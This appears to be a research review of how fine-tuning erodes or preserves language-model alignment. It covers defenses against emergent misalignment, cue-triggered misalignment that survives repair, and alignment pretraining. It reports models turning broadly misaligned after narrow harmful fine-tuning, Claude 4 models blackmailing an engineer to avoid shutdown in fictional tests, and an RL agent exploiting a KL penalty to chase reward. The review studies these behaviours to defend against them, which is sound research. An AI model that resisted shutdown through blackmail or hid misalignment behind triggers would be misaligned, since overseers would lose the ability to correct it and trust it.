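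Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on insecure code, one from before alignment training and one from after. The version from before alignment training gave misaligned answers more often, but they warn that its insecure code and its misaligned answers were hard to tell apart.

The reference model should therefore be the chat model that has already had alignment training. With LoRA, keeping it available during training takes little extra memory, because switching off the learned correction restores the reference model.

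### Five defenses

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defenses that a company could use when it lets customers fine-tune its models. They held that a good defense should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow task, leave harmless tasks learnable, and keep replies coherent. The model should be able to learn the narrow task even when that task is harmful, which helps show whether a defense targets the broad effect or just blocks learning.

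Two of the defenses are a KL penalty, computed on the fine-tuning data, and LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the features. The third is steering with a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a character trait. The model answers the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under one to be helpful, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

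e = mean(h_evil) − mean(h_helpful)

During fine-tuning, the developer adds αe, a multiple of the evil direction e, to the activations at one layer, and removes it afterwards. This way, the weights don't need to change to fit the harmful data. Suppose that fitting that data requires the activations to sit 5 units further along e. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce all 5 units. If the added vector already supplies them, the weights can stay as they are, and the shift disappears when the developer removes the vector.

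Inoculation prompting takes a similar approach using instructions in the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. To prevent emergent misalignment, they instruct the model to be evil during training.

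The fifth defense mixes ordinary, safe conversations into the harmful data. It is a form of replay that uses examples of aligned behavior instead of pretraining text.

### Results on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using LoRA at rank 32. Each of their four datasets had 5,400 training examples of either insecure code or subtly harmful advice on law, medicine or security. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

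The table gives percentages of answers. The last three columns are averages over the four datasets. The safe data increased the number of training examples by 5%.

| Defense | Medical data, 7B: misaligned on general questions | Medical data, 7B: harmful on medical questions | Average, 7B: misaligned on general questions | Average, 7B: incoherent on general questions | Average, 32B: misaligned on general questions |
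|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 51.73 | 18.8 | 18.1 | 30.3 |
| KL penalty | 1.58 | 35.77 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| LDIFS | 20.21 | 51.27 | 18.8 | 17.8 | not reported |
| Persona vector | 0.17 | 29.67 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.75 | 52.47 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| Random safe data | 4.42 | 52.00 | 2.2 | 18.5 | 5.2 |
| Selected safe data | 1.48 | 52.35 | 1.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

LDIFS had almost no effect, although it had protected CLIP's features well. Raising its strength from 0.01 to 1.0 barely changed any of the scores, including how much harmful advice the model learned. The penalty was probably too weak to keep the features from changing, so the result does not rule out feature penalties here.

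The KL penalty and the persona vector nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also blocked part of the narrow learning. Strengthening the KL penalty reduces both. On the medical data, a strength of 0.03 left narrow learning intact, but 10.25% of general answers were misaligned. At 0.3, general misalignment fell to zero, but only 6.60% of medical answers were harmful, so the model had learned little of its training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues likewise found a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment across seven methods.

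Kaczér and colleagues rate selected data as the best defense overall because mixing in safe data did not reduce narrow learning. The evidence for selected data is weaker for the larger model. With 5% added data, the KL penalty and the persona vector prevented more misalignment than selected data, which did only slightly better than random data. With 50% added data, average misalignment fell to 0.3% for selected data and 1.0% for random data.

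Each single-dataset figure comes from one training run, and the team tuned the strength of each defense on the same tests it reports. The scores also depend on the judge. When the team rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, the methods kept their ranking but the absolute numbers shifted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges or thresholds score identical answers. These problems make a difference such as 1.58% against 1.48% meaningless, but a drop from about 20% to under 2% is much too large for them to explain. Similar drops appeared on the other advice datasets.

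### How to select the safe data

Kaczér and colleagues choose safe examples that a misaligned model would find much less likely than an aligned one. They first make three misaligned models by fine-tuning on harmful datasets other than the one they are defending against. Each candidate example d then gets the score

s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_aligned(d)) / (L_aligned(d) + ε)

Here L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per token on the reply, and L_mis is the same loss averaged over the three misaligned models. The small constant ε keeps short replies with a very low loss from dominating the ranking.

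Suppose ε is 0.1 and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on each of two replies. A reply about pasta, on which the misaligned models have a loss of 1.05, scores 0.05. A reply that advises a worried user to see a doctor, on which they have a loss of 1.5, scores 0.45. A model can turn malicious and still predict the pasta reply well, so training on that reply does little to prevent the change. Training on the doctor reply works directly against the malicious persona, because a malicious model cannot predict that reply well.

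Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals of harmful requests, which made the models less coherent on general questions. The final method therefore drops any reply with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. The team estimates that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, while 100 fine-tuning runs take about 80.

Selecting the safe data also avoids the incoherence that random safe data can cause. In the medical experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, adding 50% extra random safe data raised the share of incoherent general answers from 11.21% with no defense to 29.57%. With selected data, the share was 12.07%. It was 14.54% with replies written by the original model, which fits the earlier finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs. Random data did not make the larger model less coherent.

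Adding safety data may not prevent misbehavior if the fine-tuning examples are acceptable. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on aligned examples from a research setting made four models misbehave in a setting where privacy mattered. Adding general safety data did not reliably reduce the misbehavior, even with four times as much safety data as training data.

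### What the defenses cost on harmless tasks

To check whether the defenses block useful learning, Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task with redefined operators. In one version, + and × are swapped, so 4 + 2 equals 8. They also tested questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and used reinforcement learning to improve a 3-billion-parameter model on grade-school math. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The safe data were the selected kind except in the last row, where they were random.

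| Task | Before fine-tuning | No defense | KL penalty | Persona vector | Inoculation prompt | 5% safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, + and × swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
| Arithmetic, all four operators changed | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 48.8 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Math by reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 38.3 | 91.0 | 91.3 |

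The model trained with the KL penalty learned nothing about the changed operators. The penalty applies to the fine-tuning inputs, where the task requires new answers. On ordinary arithmetic, the penalized model did better than the one without a defense (48.2% against 37.0%).

The Faroese result shows that a model can still learn some unfamiliar tasks under the KL penalty. This may be because the answers are phrases taken from a given passage, which a multilingual model may already partly know how to find. The persona vector's gain on this task held up over five runs, with an average score of 48.9% against 40.7% with no defense. Kaczér and colleagues do not know why the vector helps, though it may prevent overfitting.

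The main weakness of persona vectors appeared in reinforcement learning. Even with the vector at a fifth of its usual strength, training left math accuracy unchanged at 66.0%. The model has to write its own replies while the evil vector is acting on it, which probably leaves few correct ones to reward. These results average three runs, but each run was scored on only 100 problems.

The KL penalty may also protect a model only while it is being applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

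### Was the earlier behavior erased or displaced?

A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning has made it misaligned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, all the misaligned behaviors became rarer, but some had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

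Such a quick recovery suggests that harmful fine-tuning suppressed the aligned behavior without erasing it. About a hundred examples of secure code contain no information about how to advise someone who needs money quickly, so the model could hardly have relearned its earlier answers from them. Luo and colleagues found something similar with an artificial grammar, where the behavior disappeared long before the representations behind it did.

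OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that is most active at the marker opening each of the assistant's replies, and that becomes weaker when a model is fine-tuned on bad advice. Strengthening this one feature reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model in the study. This changed the models' activations but not their weights, so the models must still have been capable of aligned behavior.

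However, the speed of recovery may be partly an artifact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. The model recovered within 40 examples and then resisted a second round of harmful training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. They did not retest the models of Wang and colleagues, but any test of recovery can easily control for length.

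### Misbehavior that returns with the right cue

The harmful behavior can also persist in some contexts after repair. Wang and colleagues found that the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Conditional misalignment* whether broad misalignment survives in the same way. They asked the usual questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training data.

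| GPT-4o training | Misaligned, plain questions (%) | Misaligned, with the coding instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% safe conversations | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% safe conversations | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 safe conversations | near 0 | 0.41 |

Mixing in safe data hid the misalignment on the plain questions but left much of it in place. Training on safe data afterwards worked far better, although misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. The cue doesn't have to involve code. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. It then gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip.

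Inoculation prompting left similar triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with an instruction to be evil. Unlike the original model, these models became misaligned under harmless instructions, such as to be direct and honest. Training a model on its own replies weakened the effect. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers if GPT-4.1 had written the replies and 21.6% if another model had. The benefit did not carry over to a Qwen model.

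These findings matter for the safe-data defense, which leaves the narrow misbehavior in place by design. Kaczér and colleagues tested general questions and held-out medical questions, but not general questions with a medical cue. A model that passes both tests could still give malicious answers about money or politics to someone who mentions a hospital.

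## Do aligned models drift back toward their pretrained behavior?

Developers often fine-tune aligned models on harmless data, such as medical questions and answers, and this alone can make the models answer harmful requests that they used to refuse. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this loss of refusals to elasticity, a tendency of aligned models to return to their pretrained behavior. The loss is well documented, but there is only weak evidence that it involves more than ordinary forgetting of recent training, which explains most of the results.

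### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. They then sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4o mini judge the replies. MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, measures how much general knowledge the models kept (random guessing scores 25%). All figures are percentages.

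| Model | Measure | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full fine-tuning | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | unsafe replies | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| | MMLU | 68.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unsafe replies | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| | MMLU | 74.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 71.7 |

Extra safety training did not prevent later fine-tuning from making a Llama model unsafe. After training on about 10,000 additional refusals, the model gave no unsafe replies, but after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, 59.6% of its replies were unsafe.

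Fine-tuning damages safety more when the examples' gradients conflict with the safety training, but the damage can occur without that conflict. Some researchers blame a few unusual examples with conflicting gradients. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. It still gave unsafe replies to 53% of the requests, compared with 76% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

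Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that fine-tuning on harmless data increased harmful replies for both models and both datasets they tested. The size of the increase varied between runs. After four passes through the same data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one random seed and 82% under another. The increase was much smaller when that model trained on its own answers to the same questions. Training on a model's own outputs also reduced forgetting in the studies of reinforcement learning.

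### The model as a compressor

The elasticity argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code stores that token in −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 6.6 bits at 1%. Lowering the prediction loss therefore means the training data can be stored in fewer bits.

Ji and colleagues treat a trained model as a single code for three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and the later fine-tuning data D₃. Their ideal code gives each possible reply, up to a length limit set by the model's size, a probability equal to its frequency in the combined data, so each dataset counts in proportion to its size.

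Their Theorem 3.2 describes what happens as D₃ grows from almost nothing. With k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, it states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both rates positive

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the code fits the pretraining and alignment data, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". A small new dataset worsens both fits, but the fit to the alignment data worsens about k times faster.

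Suppose a model is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and aligned on 100 million, so that k is 100,000. If later fine-tuning increases the code length of the alignment data by 0.1 bits per token, it changes the code length of the pretraining data by only about a millionth of a bit per token.

Ji and colleagues compare this drift to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch to the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If they are right, developers could make alignment last longer by putting more material about intended behavior into pretraining, as alignment midtraining does.

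### Where the theorem falls short

The factor of k holds, but the claim that both fits get worse does not. An ideal code for the combined data already has the smallest possible total length, so a tiny change to it leaves the total unchanged to first order:

|D₁| × (change per token in D₁) + |D₂| × (change per token in D₂) = 0

The change per token is therefore k times larger for the alignment data, but has the opposite sign. The published proof gives both changes the same sign because it omits a term as large as its final result.

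The direction of the change depends on the new data, D₃. If D₃ resembles the pretraining data and contradicts the alignment data, the fit to pretraining improves very slightly and the fit to alignment worsens k times as much. This is the drift Ji and colleagues describe. If D₃ consists of refusals, the reverse happens. If all three datasets are unrelated, as the theorem assumes, the fit to the alignment data improves slightly, because the new data spread the code's probability more evenly.

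The theorem also assumes that the model compresses all its data together, whereas real models train on one dataset after another. During fine-tuning, gradient descent lowers only the loss on the new data, and pretraining affects the result only through the starting weights. The order of training would not change a joint code, but it does change real models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a study by Ung and colleagues in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before it. Ordinary forgetting predicts this, because the most recent training has had the least time to fade.

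### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two parts of elasticity. Resistance means that a pretrained model is hard to move away from its original behavior. Rebound means that the more alignment training a model has had, the faster later training reverses that training's effects.

To measure resistance to fine-tuning, one study fine-tuned pretrained Llama models and saved three checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint answered new prompts, and the other checkpoints were trained on those answers. Training checkpoint 2 on checkpoint 1's answers moves it back toward the pretrained model, while training checkpoint 1 on checkpoint 2's answers moves it forward. The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096, on losses of about 0.15 to 0.32.

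However, the two directions use different text. If an earlier checkpoint writes more predictable answers, those answers give a lower loss regardless of the model's history. Measuring how predictable each set of answers is would show whether this is the case.

To study rebound, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe replies), then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behavior. The early fall was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). On film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative examples came first and when the second stage used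 DPO.

Ordinary learning could explain much of this. Larger models with more pretraining may learn the negative examples faster, and those examples train the model against the positive behavior whether or not it also tends to return to its pretrained behavior. Reversing the order of training rules out a special preference for negative text but not this explanation. Ordinary learning is hardest to reconcile with the finding that the models with the most positive training ended up worse, since one would expect them to keep some of their lead.

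### Rebound without a pull toward pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rapid return in pretrained models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Conversely, models that had learned to give harmful advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice.

They explain this through S, the probability that the model gives an aligned reply. In the simplest case, with one-token replies and no influence between different replies, each training step changes S in proportion to S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive), where

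rebound = −S Σ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σ bᵢ²

drive = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ

Here aᵢ, bᵢ and pᵢ are the shares of reply i among the aligned replies, the misaligned replies and the new training data. The rebound term arises because each step lowers a reply's score in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. This term does not depend on the pretraining data, so a model can rebound without retaining anything from pretraining.

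The rebound is strongest when the model's aligned replies are all the same. Suppose S is 0.9 and the misaligned replies are spread evenly over ten options. If every aligned reply is the same sentence, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned replies are also spread evenly over ten options, it is −0.08.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on refusals with four levels of variety, from one fixed sentence to replies rewritten in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster during later fine-tuning, even when the new data were harmless Alpaca instructions.

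A pull toward pretraining also does not explain what remains after the reversal. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until safety was back at its starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with a longer first round of safety training relearned faster. Even before relearning, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through the longest first round and its reversal gave the original safe replies a higher average log-probability per token (−1.04) than it had before any safety training (−1.38). Some of this may reflect the writing style of the safe replies, which all came from one model. The result still fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a model can lose a behavior long before it loses what supports that behavior.

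### Did the damaged models return to their pretrained state?

Guo and colleagues' results provide a further test of elasticity, since a model that returns to its pretrained state should keep the knowledge it gained in pretraining. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama scored 28% on MMLU, barely above guessing, so it had lost much of its pretrained knowledge as well as its safety. With LoRA, it kept its knowledge but lost much of its safety. The LoRA result fits elasticity, but it also fits the explanation that models forget whatever they learned last.

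A few safety examples restored safe behavior. Ten reduced unsafe replies to zero after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after 5,000 examples. Even without further training, starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals. In the same model, replacing the last layer's activations with those from before the damage restored 97% of its preference for refusing over complying. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Training an unaligned pretrained model on ten refusals would show how much of the quick recovery depends on earlier alignment.

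They also compared safety with other skills they had trained shortly before the Alpaca examples. The original chat models already had most of these skills, so they are a poor test. The clearest new gain was in Qwen's score for recalling facts from news articles, which rose from 32.1 to 39.4 and fell only to 37.9 after 100 Alpaca examples. If models generally drifted back toward their earlier state, more of this gain should have disappeared.

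Some explanations for the fragility of safety don't rely on elasticity. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss steers training toward the few directions that safety depends on, even when the first steps point elsewhere. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several others, including one based on evidence that alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

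### Which training examples do the damage?

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied elasticity to individual training examples. They measured the size of each example's gradient, which shows how strongly the example pushes the model to change. They then fine-tuned chat models on subsets of 3,000 of the 15,000 Dolly instructions, each chosen in a different way.

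A Qwen model gave unsafe replies to 2.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 18.4% after fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after fine-tuning on random examples, and 5.8% after fine-tuning on those nearest the median gradient. The largest-gradient model also ended up closer to the pretrained model than the median-gradient model did (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned model (0.25 against 0.17). Bach and colleagues interpret this as elasticity acting through particular examples.

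Their audit of the data suggests a simpler explanation. The largest-gradient examples had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the median, and many were classification or short factual questions. Chat models usually write longer answers, so training on these examples may weaken the model's chat style and perhaps its tendency to refuse as well. The evidence that these gradients point back toward the pretrained weights is also weak. Among the weights in Llama's last layer that alignment had changed most, the average cosine similarity was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for moderate ones.

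The selection method works well, whatever the mechanism. From each batch, it drops examples with unusually high or low loss and trains on the 20% whose gradients are nearest the median. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four tasks in a row: general instructions, math, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over the training stages.

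| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty toward the aligned model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Gradients nearest the median | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Training on the examples with median gradients gave an average task accuracy between 0.1 points lower and 3.9 points higher than training on all the examples. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still but lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Capping large gradients instead of removing those examples helped little, and 31.2% of Qwen2.5's replies were unsafe. Selecting examples adds about 50% to training time, and the results vary a lot. The Llama figure of 18.3 has a standard deviation of 17.3 points.

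The KL penalty hardly helped, although a similar penalty nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. Harmless training data contain few requests that an aligned model would refuse, so a penalty computed on them may not increase when the model stops refusing such requests.

### Other ways to make safety last

Work by Huang and colleagues suggests using varied refusals in the original alignment training. Developers can also replay safety examples during later fine-tuning, but *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many makes a model refuse harmless questions. LoRA helps with small datasets, but its protection weakens as the data grow. Llama's share of unsafe replies, for example, rose from 2.4% to 44.8%.

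## Does preserving pretrained generalization help or hinder lasting alignment?

Staying close to the pretrained model preserves how it behaves in situations that alignment training leaves out, which helps alignment last if that behavior is good and hinders it if the behavior is bad. Several teams have therefore tried to improve the pretrained model's behavior by training it on documents about well-behaved AI before the usual fine-tuning. These documents can strongly influence a model when the fine-tuning data fit more than one motive, but in one test a few contradicting examples reversed most of the effect.

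### The argument for staying close

One premise is that pretraining already gives a model the intended behavior, among many others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training (all the training after pretraining) mostly selects and refines one of the characters a language model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. It cites evidence that features in a model's activations usually keep their meaning through post-training. It also describes an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

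The other premise is that alignment data fit more than one rule, so something besides the data must determine which one the model learns. Suppose a model can reply either as a helpful character or as a flatterer who always agrees with the user. The user is right in every fine-tuning example, so both characters would give the same reply. If the pretrained model favors the helpful character 9 to 1, an ideal learner keeps those odds, because the examples are equally likely under both. The model then corrects the user's mistakes 90% of the time. The good behavior extends to a case that training never covered, and a fine-tuning method that disrupted the pretrained odds could lose it.

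### The argument against staying close

If the pretrained model instead favors the flatterer 9 to 1, the same examples produce a model that corrects the user only 10% of the time. Pretraining text contains many bad characters, including AIs. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of fictional AI villains. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal.

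An unwanted ability can also remain easy to relearn after a model stops showing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then trained it to match the outputs of a second model that had seen only English, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to match the same outputs. All three models then behaved almost identically. Over 500 steps of training on Korean, however, the model that had once learned Korean recovered it quickly, while the randomly initialized network learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same pattern.

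Their remedy deliberately moves the model away from its pretrained weights. After training a model to suppress an ability, they damage its weights with random noise N:

θ = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

α sets how much of the model the noise replaces, and β sets the size of the noise. The method then trains the damaged model to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise was added. This is weight interpolation with noise in place of the pretrained model. At its strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. The experiments tested abilities against deliberate relearning attacks, so they do not show that a disposition such as flattery would return as easily. Elasticity, a disputed tendency, would strengthen the argument against staying close to the pretrained model, but the argument does not depend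 on it.

A penalty on distance may also fail to rule out bad behavior in new situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied an idealized reference model that predicts what trusted people would do by weighing every possible program, with less weight on longer ones. One program might predict these people well, while a second copies it until some new kind of event happens and then pursues the reward by any means. If the addition takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. This ratio stays the same until the event happens, because both programs have made identical predictions.

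A reinforcement learning agent can therefore wait for the event, switch to pursuing the reward, and incur a total KL penalty of only about Δ bits, even if the trusted people would never act that way. More training data hardly helps, because the simplest events that are still new become more complicated extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned Mixtral with a KL penalty and found that the agent exploited the reference model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviors. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic. Real language models only approximate the ideal predictor, so the theorem is a reason for concern about very capable agents and doesn't measure how current ones behave. On familiar inputs, a KL penalty can also be too strict. In one case, it stopped a model from learning redefined arithmetic.

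### What would the starting model do?

Both arguments depend on what the starting model would do in cases the training data leave out. CLIP could already recognize a sketch of a lemon, so methods that stayed close to it did well. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards still depends on the starting model because, as *RL's Razor* showed, it tends to preserve the relative probabilities that model gave to equally rewarded replies, whether those replies come from a good character or a bad one.

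In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced this behavior to a gap in the training data. Almost all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without software tools, whereas in the tests they acted on their own using tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that where safety training has gaps, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining and continue the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI.

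Several findings support this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that safety training had attached to one character. Further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior, so it was probably not the cause. Changing what the base model expects of AI characters, while keeping the later fine-tuning data the same, also reduced the misbehavior.

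### Adding good examples to pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much the starting point matters by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI chose the aligned action for one model and the misaligned action for the other.

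The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents described scenarios like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not like those in the questions drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training, in percent.

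| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the researchers tested them with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the article questions, the model pretrained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, which imitation alone would not explain.

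The documents can be added late in training. When they made up half of a final billion tokens, with replayed data as the other half, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. Other evidence on timing is mixed. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models stayed safest after harmless fine-tuning on math when safety data was introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining. With SafeBeam, a different way of generating replies, introducing it at the beginning was best.

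Adding aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, and adding them only late in training lowered it to 47%. The documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. The alignment test is also close to the training data, because Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each article question. The textbook questions cover new scenarios but keep the same two-option format, and a model that picks the right option may still act badly in a long task.

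*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this on a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. OpenAI researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of the same documents, either aligned or misaligned, then applied reasoning training with no safety component. On the two-option questions, the models ranked as Tice and colleagues would predict, but the differences were smaller. In open conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document generally did as well as or better than the model trained on neither, with little consistent difference between the two kinds. In agentic tests, the three versions were indistinguishable on average.

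OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AI in the story behaves. The researchers tried only one kind of document and mixed in no other data, so the result is stronger evidence against this specific setup than against the general approach.

### Explaining the reasons

OpenAI's experiment is an example of alignment midtraining, which continues pretraining on documents about intended AI behavior before the usual fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues report much better results with richer documents. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, and included stories about AI characters who behaved admirably and explained their reasons. Training on a large set of these documents, followed by ordinary chat training, cut the rate of blackmail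 from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

The improvement also survived reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model from four starting points, three of which had first learned from constitutional documents. Those three stayed ahead throughout, and the gains from reinforcement learning added to the gains from the documents. But the reinforcement learning used tasks that reward harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment does not show what would happen if the rewards favored a competing motive, and Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

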